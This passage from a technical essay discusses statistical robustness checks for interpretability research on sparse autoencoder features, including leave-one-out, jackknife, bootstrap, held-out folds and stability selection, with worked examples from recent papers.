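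Both figures are hypothetical worst cases. Gemma's mean would drop to 0.05 only if the ablation had moved the probe from near certainty to near certainty of the opposite on one step, which would then supply 68 percent of the total change. But p could equally have changed by 0.146 on every step, with one step close enough to the dividing line to reverse, and then removing any step would leave the mean unchanged. The mean is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. For GPT-OSS, the distribution hardly matters, since the lowest leave-one-out mean must be between 0.37 and 0.431 however the effects are spread over the ten steps.

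The same inequality tells a reader how large a published mean has to be. To guarantee that the mean stays at or above a cut-off c whichever step is removed, m must be at least

c + (1 − c)/n

With a cut-off of 0.1, the mean fall in p must be at least 0.19 over ten steps, or 0.109 over a hundred, to guarantee that it stays at or above the cut-off when any one step is left out. Gemma's 0.146 would be enough with a hundred steps but not with ten. A lower mean may still be robust, but the reader needs the individual values to find out. Publishing the value of p before ablation would also help, because a probability that starts at 0.6 cannot fall by more than 0.6.

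Tatsat and Shater could have used a larger sample. They measured the GPT-OSS probe's accuracy on 1,993 held-out steps, and repeating the ablation on all of them would have required only the stored feature strengths and some arithmetic. With that many steps, removing one could not lower a mean of 0.431 by as much as 0.001.

This reassurance depends on the ceiling of 1. Where effects have no ceiling, one item can decide the result of a very large sample. Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a trial of small loans that covered about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, and removing one household changed it to +0.4. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign alone is not very alarming. But removing 15 households changed the estimate to +7.03 (standard error 2.55), which is statistically significant.

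### One feature out of 240

Ablation effects on a language model's output often have no ceiling either. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, an August study of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, measures them with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Noël removes one feature's contribution from the activations at one token and compares the model's predictions for the next token before and after:

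KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v))

The sum is over every possible next token v, where p(v) is the token's probability before the ablation and p′(v) is its probability after. The KL divergence is zero if the predictions stay the same, and it grows without limit as the ablation pushes the probability of a previously likely token towards zero.

Here the items are features instead of prompts. Each feature in a sample has one number, its effect, and leaving a feature out means deleting its number before summarising the rest. This checks claims about a whole autoencoder, such as the claim that its features have larger or more varied effects than a control's.

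The features' effects are very uneven. Noël took samples of 300 features from nine autoencoders in Gemma Scope, Google's collection for its Gemma models. The strongest feature in a sample had 33 to 464 times the median effect, and the top 5 percent accounted for 36 to 73 percent of the total.

In a sample of 240 features, removing the strongest one lowered what Noël calls the variance ratio from 42.1 to 7.2. The paper does not formally define this ratio, but it appears to be the variance of the effects in a trained autoencoder divided by the variance in a control. One of Noël's controls uses random directions with no training. Another comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where training could turn each direction only slightly from its random starting point. On this reading, effects vary far more in the trained autoencoder than in the control, mostly because of one feature.

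One feature can matter this much because the variance is an average of *squared* distances from the mean. If the control's variance stays fixed, the fall from 42.1 to 7.2 implies that this feature supplied 83 percent of the sample's total squared distance from the mean. It must have been about 34 standard deviations from the mean of the other 239 features, measured in the standard deviation of those 239. Yet including it moves the mean by only about 0.14 of that standard deviation. Noël reports that the ratio of medians did not change.

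A ratio of 7.2 is still well above 1. The remaining features may vary more than the control's, or the next strongest few may account for most of what is left. Removing a single feature is not enough to tell which.

### The jackknife curve and the bootstrap

Researchers often use the bootstrap to express the uncertainty in such a ratio. They draw 240 features at random from the sample of 240, putting each one back before drawing the next, and recompute the ratio. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95 percent of the results as an interval.

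When one feature dominates, the result of each draw depends mostly on how many times that feature is included. It is missing from about 37 percent of the draws, appears once in another 37 percent, and appears at least twice in the rest. If the control again stays fixed, the ratio is around 7 when the feature is missing, 42 when it appears once and 77 when it appears twice. The very wide interval would rightly make a reader cautious, but the reader could not tell from its endpoints that a single feature was responsible.

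Noël objects that the bootstrap includes these few features in some resamples and omits them from others, while still treating them as representative of a population. That would be reasonable if other samples contained similar features at a similar rate, but one extreme feature is almost no evidence about that rate. Noël recommends instead reporting a jackknife curve, which shows how the statistic changes as features are left out. Removing the strongest feature, then the two strongest, and so on would show whether the ratio settles near 7 or keeps falling.

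The curve is better for finding out what a result depends on, but it cannot correct for luck in the sampling. One of the Gemma Scope autoencoders in Noël's study has 16,384 features, so a random sample of 240 has about a 1.5 percent chance of including any particular one (somewhat more if the sample excludes inactive features). If no other feature in an autoencoder of this size matched the dominant one, nearly all samples of 240 would have missed it and given a ratio closer to 7. Neither the jackknife nor the bootstrap would then have indicated that it existed.

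Noël also uses the bootstrap to show how little one can learn about extreme effects from a sample of about 200 features. The upper end of the interval for the control's 99th percentile was 11.3 times the lower end, and the share of trained features above that percentile could be anywhere from 4.2 to 39.6 percent. Noël concludes that published aggregate comparisons on a few hundred features "cannot distinguish anything".

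One feature can decide a statistic about extremes, but it matters much less to a statistic about typical features. Noël's comparison of a trained autoencoder with an untrained control used 240 features. It divided each feature's effect by the size of the change that the ablation made to the activations, then took the median of the pairwise ratios between the two samples. The median ratio was 2.10, with a fairly narrow interval from 1.84 to 2.42. One extreme feature has little influence on such a median because it contributes only a small fraction of the pairs.

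For medians, the jackknife is the weaker of the two methods. *The V-fold jackknife for semiparametric inference* (2026) recounts Bradley Efron's 1979 result that leaving out one observation at a time can fail to measure the uncertainty of a sample median. For example, if 240 effects are sorted by size, the median lies halfway between the 120th and the 121st. Removing any of the lower 120 makes the 121st the new median, and removing any of the upper 120 makes it the 120th. The estimate of uncertainty therefore depends entirely on the gap between those two effects. So it is unsurprising that Noël's median ratio did not move, and this is no evidence that it would be the same in a new sample.

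### Claims about dominant features

A claim about the whole autoencoder has a problem if it depends on one feature. If a researcher reports that trained features generally have more varied effects than a control's features, but leaving out one feature removes most of the difference, the report should be about that feature. This check doesn't count against a claim that one particular feature has a far larger effect than the others, because leaving that feature out removes what the claim describes.

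A dominant feature may still be uninteresting. The strongest feature Noël found had 12 times the effect of the second strongest, and it promotes the letter k in the model's output. KL divergence tends to give high scores to features like this, which act directly on the next token.

Summaries that mention "the top 5 percent" can hide the same dependence. In a sample of 300, the top 5 percent is 15 features. If one feature had 464 times the effect of each of the other 299, the top 15 would account for 63 percent of the total effect, although 14 of them were no stronger than the rest. Reporting the strongest feature's share separately would avoid the confusion.

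A feature's rank can be fragile even when no item is extreme. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing 0.003 percent of the votes on Chatbot Arena could change which model came first. The site ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Because each vote records only that preference, the leading models were probably nearly tied. A researcher who names the strongest feature should therefore also give the size of its lead.

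To test whether a dominant feature's own effect is general, a researcher has to leave out tokens or passages of text, just as one would leave out prompts. Leaving out features does not test this. Researchers usually measure the effect at the token where the feature is most active, and Noël's main finding is that this choice matters a great deal. Among six autoencoders trained from the same starting point on Google's Gemma 2 2B, any two had the same most active token for only 13.9 percent of features on average. In one analysis, 67.4 percent of the variance in measured effects came from differences among tokens for the same feature in the same autoencoder.

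Noël also describes an effect that came from 5 of 93 features and disappeared when the evaluation used four times as much text. Leaving out features could have identified the five, but showing that their effect was unstable required more text.

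## Choosing the features again with some prompts held out

In the simplest leave-one-out check, the researcher chooses the features once, using every prompt, and removes prompts only when recomputing the scores. Each removed prompt has therefore already influenced which features are scored. To test how well a method of choosing features works on new prompts, the researcher has to set some prompts aside, choose the features using the rest, and measure those features' effects on the prompts set aside.

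### Selection bias

Suppose none of 20,000 features has any real effect on a behaviour, and each feature's measured effect on each of ten prompts is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical feature's mean over the ten prompts will be within about 0.3 of zero, but the largest of the 20,000 means will be about 1.27. If the researcher picks that feature and removes one prompt at a time, the lowest leave-one-out mean will be about 1.10. The feature looks robust, yet its expected effect on an eleventh prompt is zero. The check can detect a high mean that depends on one prompt, but a feature picked from 20,000 usually has a high mean because the noise happened to be high on several prompts.

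The researcher could instead repeat the whole search ten times, each time leaving out a different one of the ten prompts and measuring the chosen feature only on that prompt. The ten measurements would average about zero, so the gap between zero and 1.27 is selection bias.

Researchers who study gene activity have the same problem, with thousands of genes and few patients. *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, a study of ovarian cancer detection, cites an experiment in which selection bias produced perfect classification on entirely fake data. *Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes the remedy. The researcher divides the samples into ten parts, excludes one, ranks the genes on the other nine, and makes predictions for the excluded part. The researcher repeats this for each part and averages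 the ten error rates.

A milder form of the bias can remain after this procedure. *Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes studies that choose several sets of genes from the training samples alone, then use the held-out samples to decide which set is best. A researcher would make the same mistake by choosing features from each fold's training prompts but using the held-out prompts to decide how many features to keep or how strongly to steer with them.

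The selected features may differ between folds, so the average held-out effect measures the selection method rather than any particular feature. Whether a particular feature belongs on the list depends on how consistently it is selected across folds.

### Five folds and two scores

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) held out prompts to compare ways of choosing features for ablation. They used GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their eleven tasks have short correct answers and include naming a country's capital, adding two numbers and indirect object identification. They measured the effect as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, in units of its standard deviation within the task. They randomly assigned 7,063 of 8,828 prompts to selection and the rest to evaluation,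 then removed ten duplicates from the evaluation set, leaving 1,755 prompts.

One of their two main scores, FDFI (flow-disentangled feature importance), uses only the features' activity. It starts from a linear regression that predicts the answer's log-probability from each feature's average strength over the prompt. Because features are often correlated, the method converts them into uncorrelated variables, estimates how much each variable contributes to the prediction, and passes these contributions back to the features:

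φ_l = Σ_k (L_lk)² φ_k

Here φ_l is the importance of feature l, φ_k is the importance of the k-th uncorrelated variable, and L_lk is the weight connecting the two. Features are ranked by φ_l divided by its standard error. Those that pass a significance test, corrected for the number of features, become the task's candidates.

The other score, attribution, estimates what ablation would do, with the same straight-line approximation that Dupre la Tour and Mossing used:

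a_j = average over prompts of −Σ_t z_tj (g_t · d_j)

Here, z_tj is the strength of feature j at token t, d_j is its direction, and g_t is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. A positive a_j means setting the feature to zero should make the answer more probable. The score of a set is the absolute value of the sum of its members' a_j. The best set of ten therefore contains the features with either the ten highest values or the ten lowest, so its members will nearly always affect the answer's probability in the same direction.

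For each task, Guo and colleagues divided up to 200 evaluation prompts into five folds and held out each fold in turn. They formed the attribution set from the other four folds. The FDFI set contained the candidates with the largest FDFI statistics. Each set had as many features as the task had candidates, up to ten. They then zeroed all the features in a set on the held-out prompts, at every token but the first, and recorded the mean change in the answer's log-probability. Finally, they averaged the absolute values of these mean changes across the five folds.

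The held-out prompts influence neither set. The attribution set is chosen again in each of the five folds, while the FDFI ranking stays the same because it comes from the separate selection prompts. Guo and colleagues also formed four comparison sets from the training folds, using a correlation, a rank test, a difference between class means and the coefficient of a linear probe.

The table compares the attribution sets with the other sets in 28 combinations of model and task. The second column gives the published mean difference in effect. The third gives the mean difference without Gemma 2 9B, recalculated from the published averages for each model.

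| Attribution compared with | Mean difference | Without Gemma 2 9B | Combinations where attribution had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.949 | 0.35 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.933 | 0.31 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference between class means | 0.724 | 0.13 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.058 | 0.46 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.492 | 0.00 | 23 of 28 |

Attribution's advantage over correlation, the rank test and the probe is smaller without Gemma 2 9B but doesn't disappear. Its average advantage over FDFI comes entirely from that model. Attribution still had a larger effect than FDFI in at least 13 of the other 18 combinations, so a few large differences in FDFI's favour must offset those results, probably on Gemma 2 2B, where FDFI did better on average. When Guo and colleagues resampled tasks, the interval for the difference ran from −0.179 to 1.441, and they concluded that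 the comparison does not distinguish the two methods.

Attribution's win over correlation is unsurprising, since attribution estimates the effect that the test measures. Measuring a set's *total* effect also favours attribution, because FDFI ignores the direction of each feature's influence and can choose features whose effects cancel out. The held-out prompts add evidence that attribution's advantage isn't just a close fit to the prompts used to choose the features. Guo and colleagues caution that whether a larger ablation effect makes a better intervention depends on the goal.

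They say activity scores are weak because ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along the directions in which the activations happen to vary, and an ablation usually moves the activations in some other direction. When they ablated features one at a time, attribution predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, against 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The probe scored low partly because they had it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no change for any feature that was inactive there, and they counted that as a wrong sign.

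### Turkey, Lebanon and Italy

Guo and colleagues illustrate the two scores with a task in which Gemma 2 9B names the language of a country. They picked the example using a rule that required attribution to have the larger effect, so the example is not evidence in favour of attribution. The task has 45 evaluation prompts, so in each fold features are chosen on about 36 prompts and tested on about nine.

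Ablating the top FDFI feature on "In Turkey, people commonly speak" barely changes the probability of "Turkish", from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raises it to 0.403, although this ablation changes the activations only a quarter as much. The next table shows the effect of ablating ten features together on three held-out prompts. Each prediction is the sum of the ten attributions for that prompt.

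| | Turkey | Lebanon | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.349 | 0.448 | 0.622 |
| After ablating the FDFI set | 0.334 | 0.446 | 0.562 |
| Predicted change, FDFI set | −0.043 | −0.008 | +0.176 |
| Actual change, FDFI set | −0.062 | −0.006 | −0.142 |
| After ablating the attribution set | 0.457 | 0.511 | 0.593 |
| Predicted change, attribution set | +0.479 | +0.187 | +0.316 |
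| Actual change, attribution set | +0.381 | +0.188 | −0.066 |

On the Italy prompt, ablating either set was predicted to make "Italian" more probable but made it less probable. Adding up ten attributions assumes that each feature's effect is linear and that the features do not affect one another. The linear assumption worked well on this prompt for the two features that Guo and colleagues also ablated singly. They point out that the set ablations changed the activations five to six times as much as one of those single ablations did. But the size of the change can't be the whole explanation, because the attribution set's change was almost as large on the Lebanon prompt, where the prediction was nearly exact. Interactions between the features are a likely cause. In a separate analysis of set ablations, Guo and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, the model in this example, was the only one where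 interactions made up more than half of the prediction error.

A result on held-out prompts can depend on just one of them. Over these three prompts, the mean change is 0.168 for the attribution set and −0.070 for the FDFI set. Without the Turkey prompt, the means are 0.061 and −0.074, so the FDFI set has the larger effect. Three prompts are too few to rank the methods, and over the whole task the attribution set had the larger effect by 0.155. Still, researchers who hold prompts out should also run a leave-one-out check on the held-out results.

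### Leaving out one task of four

In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) repeated a feature search with whole tasks held out. Each feature is a number that summarises how the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, change from layer to layer as it processes a text. None comes from a sparse autoencoder. Some measure how similar the activations of adjacent layers are, some how much the activations vary between tokens, and some the balance between the model's two main kinds of component. Saghir used them to detect unusual inputs, such as toxic messages among ordinary ones. The detector rates an input as more unusual the further its features lie from those of a reference set of normal texts.

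Saghir measured the detector's performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the keys audit. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give normal inputs larger distances than unusual ones.

Saghir used a greedy search that started with 21 candidate features. At each step, it tried deleting each remaining feature and made the deletion that left the best score, until three features remained. Saghir kept the best-scoring set from any step. This takes 225 trials, compared with about two million possible subsets. The score was the average AUROC over four tasks, but the search could reverse the detector's direction on any task, so an AUROC of 0.4 counted as much as one of 0.6. With all four tasks, the search chose nine features. Saghir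 then ran it four more times, leaving out a different task each time, and tested the chosen features on that task with the direction fixed.

| Task left out | Features chosen without it | AUROC on it (95% interval) | AUROC with the nine features chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 8 | 0.430 (0.378–0.498) | 0.420 |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 0.777 (0.701–0.838) | 0.850 |
| HateSpeech | 12 | 0.431 (0.382–0.478) | 0.395 |
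| Spam | 10 | 0.818 (0.755–0.884) | 0.848 |

All four values are closer to 0.5 when the task is left out of the search. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because the search rewards distance from 0.5 in either direction. The average distance falls by about a sixth, from 0.221 to 0.184. Some of the drop may come from losing useful information, since including spam in the search can reveal something true about spam.

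Saghir's main claim, that the detector ranks toxic and hateful texts backwards, holds up in this test, though only narrowly for ToxicChat. The result could still be biased, as Saghir acknowledges, because the 21 candidate features were designed on the same four tasks. The Jailbreak result also depends on the search's scoring rule. When Saghir no longer let the search reverse the detector's direction, it chose only six features with Jailbreak held out, and their AUROC on that task was 0.539, with an interval that included chance.

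### Selection frequency and Jaccard overlap

Two measures describe how similar the selected features are across folds. A feature's selection frequency is the share of folds in which it is selected. The Jaccard overlap between two folds' lists is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 100 features that share 90 have an overlap of 90/110, or about 0.82.

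Lists can also overlap by chance. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the expected overlap between two random sets of k features out of d at about k/(2d − k). For two sets of ten from Saghir's 21 candidates, this is 0.31, so a moderate overlap would mean little. For two sets of 100 from 20,000 features, it is 0.0025, so almost any overlap looks impressive.

A high selection frequency does little to rule out features that depend on a single prompt. Feature A, the invented feature with one strong prompt out of eight, is left out only in the fold without that prompt, so its selection frequency under leave-one-out is 7/8. With 35 prompts it would be 34/35. *Enhancing Interpretability of Gene Signatures with Prior Biological Knowledge* describes a common rule that keeps every variable appearing on at least a given number of the folds' lists. Under leave-one-out, this rule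 would reject A only if it required a variable to appear on every list.

High overlap between leave-one-out lists is weak evidence that the features have a real effect. Each fold leaves out one prompt, so any two folds share all but two of the prompts and would produce similar lists even if the features were noise. The table shows the expected overlap for 20,000 features with no real effect, when the researcher ranks them by mean effect and keeps the top 100.

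| How the researcher forms the two sets of prompts | Prompts in common | Features in common | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 148 prompts | 99% | 87 | 0.76 |
| Leave-one-out, 35 prompts | 97% | 72 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out one fold of five | 75% | 28 | 0.16 |
| Random halves | 50% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Two halves with no prompt in common | 0% | 0.5 | 0.003 |

With leave-one-out, the overlap rises with the number of prompts because each removal changes less. An overlap of 0.76 from 148 prompts would therefore be no better than noise, while the same overlap between two separate halves of the prompts would be strong evidence that the ranking reflects something the halves share. Low overlap under leave-one-out is more informative, since it means that removing one or two prompts can change much of the list.

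Choosing the same features whichever prompts are held out would show only that the choice is repeatable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found substantial Jaccard overlap between the top 100 features under three different ranking scores, but traced the vast majority of those features to particular tokens or short phrases rather than to reasoning.

### Stability selection

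Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned selection frequency into a general method for choosing variables. They run the selection about 100 times, each time on a random half of the data, and keep the variables whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off. They report that cut-offs between 0.6 and 0.9 give very similar results.

Using random halves lowers the frequency of single-item features much more than leaving out one prompt does. Feature A's strong prompt is in 35 of the 70 possible halves, so its frequency falls from 0.875 to 0.5, below any cut-off in that range. Feature C has two strong prompts and meets the criterion whenever at least one of them is present, which happens in 55 of the 70 halves. Its frequency is therefore 0.79, so although it passed the ordinary leave-one-out check, here it passes at a cut-off of 0.6 but not at 0.9.

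Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

Here V is the number of irrelevant variables the method keeps, q is the average number selected on each half, p is the total number of variables and π is the cut-off. If 100 of 20,000 features are selected on each half, the method keeps on average at most about 0.6 irrelevant features with a cut-off of 0.9, and at most 2.5 with a cut-off of 0.6. The proof assumes independent observations, irrelevant variables that are statistically interchangeable, and a selection method no worse than guessing.

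They tried stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes, after shuffling the values of all but six genes so that the shuffled genes carried no information. Ordinary cross-validation chose a model with 14 of the shuffled genes. The first four genes that stability selection chose were all among the six left unshuffled.

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, proposed a version that runs the selection on both halves of each random split. The guarantees no longer require the variables to be interchangeable.

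Stability selection would not have solved the problem in the keys audit. A random half of the 300 prompts contains about 21 of the 42 keys prompts on which the model failed, so features that respond to "keys" would keep ranking near the top. The limit on false selections doesn't apply to these features, because they really are associated with failure on prompts from those templates.

### Features that swap places

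Low agreement between folds can also be misleading. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the prompts can decide which one the method picks, and the lists will differ although the explanation has not changed.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied this problem for the lasso, a regression method that keeps only a few variables. The lasso tends to pick more or less at random among near-copies of an important variable. If there are ten equally good copies, each is selected about a tenth of the time, and stability selection may reject them all. A simulation with 200 observations included ten close copies of a hidden variable with a strong effect, and ten independent variables with weaker effects. Many of the weak variables were selected more often than the copies, although the copies were better predictors.

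Saghir's greedy search is vulnerable to the same problem. Thirteen of the 21 candidates summarise a single list of similarities between adjacent layers, and one of them is the difference between two others, the highest and lowest similarity. Two folds could delete different members of this family and still describe the same property of the model. Ranking features one by one is less vulnerable, since near-copies get similar scores and tend to enter the list together. They then change places mainly at the cut-off and at the very top, as in the keys audit, where four different features came first across five sets of prompts. In sparse autoencoders, near-copies can arise when training splits one concept among several features.

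As a remedy, Faletto and Bien propose grouping the correlated variables and counting how often the method selects *at least one* member of a group. Ten copies, each selected with a frequency of 0.1, can then have a group frequency close to 1. Before treating two features as interchangeable, a researcher should also check that they have similar effects on held-out prompts, because features that are active together can still have different effects when ablated.

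The feature groups have to come from text other than the audit's prompts. A researcher who groups features after seeing which ones swapped can make almost any list look stable, and a narrow set of prompts can make unrelated features look alike. In the keys audit, a feature for locks and one for plural nouns might both be active on "the keys" and little else in the 300 prompts, and so look like copies of each other.

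## Leaving out groups of prompts

A feature can pass the leave-one-out check even though its effect comes entirely from two prompts, as the invented feature C did. Suppose two of ten prompts are near-duplicates, and a feature has an effect of 0.5 on each of them and none on the other eight, so its mean effect is 0.10. Removing one near-duplicate leaves a mean of 0.5/9, or about 0.056, which is still above the cut-off of 0.05, so the feature passes. The mean falls to zero only when both are removed.

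The check gave the wrong answer because it treated the set as ten items when there were really only nine. The solution is to make the group the item. If a group G contains n_G prompts, the mean without it is

(n·m − sum of the effects in G) / (n − n_G)

and the researcher recomputes this once for each group. A group can be a pair of near-duplicates, all the prompts that share a word (like the 45 prompts about keys), or everything from one template, dataset or person.

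### Finding the groups

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) removed near-duplicate prompts before running any model. They had GPT-5.4 write short prompts and rejected any that overlapped too much with an earlier one. One measure was the Jaccard overlap between the two prompts' tokens, with a limit of 0.92. They accepted 1,000 prompts and rejected 108, nearly all as duplicates.

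A limit of 0.92 catches only very close copies. If two prompts each have n different words and differ in one, their overlap is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which reaches 0.92 only when n is at least 24. One of Mei and Ma's prompts is "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." Changing "Maya" to "Olivia" gives a sentence with an overlap of only 0.83, so this rule alone would keep both. For short prompts, a researcher needs to lower the limit or read the closest pairs.

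Shared words are also easy to find in freely written prompts. The researcher lists every word that occurs in several prompts but not in most of them, and applies the formula above once for each word. With hundreds of words, removing some of these groups of prompts will lower the mean noticeably by chance, so the researcher should compare each drop with the drops from removing equally large random groups.

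Grouping prompts by topic takes more judgement. The researcher can sort the prompts by hand or have an algorithm cluster them by meaning, but should do so before looking at the features' effects. Anyone who chooses the groups afterwards can make almost any feature fail the check by putting the prompts where it has the strongest effect into one group.

### Leaving out one way of changing a prompt

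Mei and Ma studied which features change when someone alters a prompt but leaves the request more or less intact. They used six types of change: adding an irrelevant sentence, adding a distracting task, adding an instruction about how to respond, wrapping the prompt in a format such as a label, inserting punctuation, and substituting a word. Each type had five ways of making the change, which they call operators, and each operator had three versions, so every prompt had 15 variants per type. They ran the 1,000 prompts and their variants through 27 sparse autoencoders for eight models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to Llama 3.1 8B.

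They chose a separate set of features for every combination of prompt, type of change and autoencoder. They measured how much each feature's strength changed at the same point in the text, and took the 400 features that changed most as candidates. To qualify, a candidate had to change under at least four of the five operators, with at least 80 percent of those changes in the same direction. They kept the qualifying features with the largest changes, up to 20 per set.

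Mei and Ma prove that removing one operator can never reverse a feature's direction, because this rule requires at least four operators to agree. But a feature that changes under only four operators no longer qualifies if the researcher removes one of those four, because three out of four is 75 percent, below the required 80. Only a feature that changes in the same direction under all five is sure to meet both requirements whichever operator the researcher removes.

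In a harder test, Mei and Ma chose the features using four operators and then measured them on the fifth. The table compares this with a test on new versions of the same five operators. The last column gives the share of cases in which a feature changed in the direction predicted from the selection.

| Variants used for testing | Features | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of the same operators | Selected | 95.2% |
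| New versions of the same operators | Random, from the same 400 candidates | 75.8% |
| An operator left out of the selection | Selected, with all four other operators required | 89.4% |
| An operator left out of the selection | Selected, with three of the other four required | 84.8% |

The selected features failed to change as predicted in 4.8 percent of cases on new versions of operators used in the selection, and in 10.6 or 15.2 percent of cases on an operator not used in it. Leaving out one version at a time would have missed most of this difference, because two other versions of the same operator would still have been used in the selection.

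The random sets did well, probably because they came from the 400 features that had changed most. Mei and Ma report results for the random sets only on new versions of the same operators. Random features might also do worse on an unfamiliar operator, so it is unclear how much better 89.4 percent is than random selection would achieve there.

In this test, the operator left out always belonged to the same type of change as the other four. A separate comparison comes closer to leaving out a whole type. Mei and Ma trained a linear classifier to label prompts as harmful or benign from feature strengths, then measured how much each feature contributed to changes in the classifier's score when they altered a prompt. In Gemma 3 4B, the 20 features chosen for a given type of change supplied 43.0 percent of the total contribution, ignoring signs, while sets chosen for a different type supplied 32.6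 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 56.2 and 43.5 percent. In both models, a set chosen for a different type supplied about three quarters as much as a set chosen for the matching type.

Mei and Ma chose the features separately for each prompt, so these results concern new variants of the same prompt. They do not show that the same features would change on other prompts, and some evidence suggests they would not. The features that were most often unstable across the whole collection explained less than 2 percent of the variation in the classifier's score changes, about the same as random features, while the sets chosen for each prompt explained about 60 percent.

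Mei and Ma also averaged the versions of each operator before counting how many operators agreed, so that three similar versions did not count as three independent observations. When they counted all 15 variants separately, the overall ranking of the types of change barely changed, but the chosen feature sets had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.70 with the originals. About a fifth of the features on a typical list therefore depended on the decision to group the variants.

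### Random subsets

A researcher who doesn't know what the groups are can also repeat the analysis on many random subsets of the prompts, as stability selection does. Salvi and Wolfson did this in *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026). They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts, eight times each, and recorded when the computer's processors slowed down to limit heat or power use. They tested a property of the hardware rather than a feature inside the model, but the same method works for features.

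An algorithm divided the 320 runs into two clusters by the trend in this slowdown over each run, without using the prompts' labels. The clusters matched the type of prompt in 60.9 percent of runs. With random labels, the average match was 53.1 percent, which is above 50 percent because Salvi and Wolfson matched the clusters to the labels in whichever way fitted better.

They then drew 20 subsets at each even size from 22 to 40 prompts, with equal numbers of each type, and repeated the clustering on each subset. The average accuracy at each size was between 0.602 and 0.609, and the standard deviation across draws was at most 0.019. Whenever they left out a prompt, they left out all eight of its runs, which was sensible because runs of the same prompt are nearly duplicates.

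Salvi and Wolfson conclude that no particular subset of prompts drives the result. The evidence for this is good for subsets of one or two prompts. A draw of 22 prompts leaves out 9 of the 20 of each type, so any given prompt is missing from 45 percent of draws. If accuracy fell to 0.531 whenever one crucial prompt was missing, the average at this size would be about 0.57. If it fell only when both prompts in a crucial pair of the same type were missing, the average would be about 0.59. Both averages are below the published range.

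The draws rarely leave out every prompt in a larger group. If five of the emotional prompts share a theme, a draw of 22 omits all five only 0.8 percent of the time, so there is a 15 percent chance that at least one of the 20 draws does so. The published averages could also hide such a draw. If accuracy fell to 0.531 in one draw and stayed at 0.609 in the other 19, the average would be 0.605 and the standard deviation about 0.017, both within the published ranges. Reporting the lowest accuracy at each size and the prompts missing from that draw would be more informative.

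The standard deviation has to shrink as the subsets approach the full set, because the draws become more and more alike. If a researcher draws k prompts from N without repeats, the standard deviation of their mean effect across draws is

s × √((1/k) × (1 − k/N))

where s is the standard deviation of the effects among the N prompts. With 20 prompts, this is 0.20s for draws of 11, 0.05s for draws of 19, and zero for draws of 20. The same decline would occur with any prompts, however unreliable the result. Salvi and Wolfson also note that the narrowing is structural, and direct attention to the smaller subsets.

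At k = N/2, the formula gives s/√N, the ordinary standard error of the mean for the full set. Drawing about half the prompts therefore shows roughly how much the result would vary with a new set of the same size. Clustering accuracy is not a simple mean, but if the largest standard deviation, 0.019, comes from the smallest subsets, the choice of prompts makes the accuracy of 0.609 uncertain by about 0.02.

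Redrawing can't detect a problem that affects every prompt. Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge that their emotional and neutral prompts also differ in variety of vocabulary, sentence structure, grammatical person and tense. Any subset will have much the same differences, and the clusters could reflect these differences instead of emotion. To rule this out, they propose new neutral prompts that match the emotional ones in properties such as syntactic complexity.

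### Replacing the prompts

Rewriting prompts to remove something they all share, such as a word, can reveal whether a feature depends on it. Leaving out prompts cannot reveal this, because the remaining prompts still share it.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features related to the Big Five personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. For each trait, they had another model write 500 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair describe the same situation, but one ends with the reaction of a person who scores high on the trait and the other with that of a person who scores low. For each feature, they counted the high-trait sentences and the low-trait sentences on which it was active. A feature became a candidate if the two counts differed by more than 80 and at least one was above 100. They then tested the candidates by steering and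 picked one feature to represent each trait.

As a check, Zhang and colleagues had a model paraphrase all 500 pairs for every trait and repeated the search with the same thresholds. All five chosen features passed again. In the table, the counts for the original sentences are calculated from percentages in the paper's analysis of individual tokens, and the rest are published figures.

| Trait | High-trait sentences, original | High-trait sentences, paraphrased | Low-trait sentences, paraphrased | Difference on paraphrases |
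|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 | 224 | 64 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 | 349 | 20 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 429 | 446 | 148 | 298 |
| Neuroticism | 322 | 252 | 101 | 151 |
| Openness | 234 | 208 | 113 | 95 |

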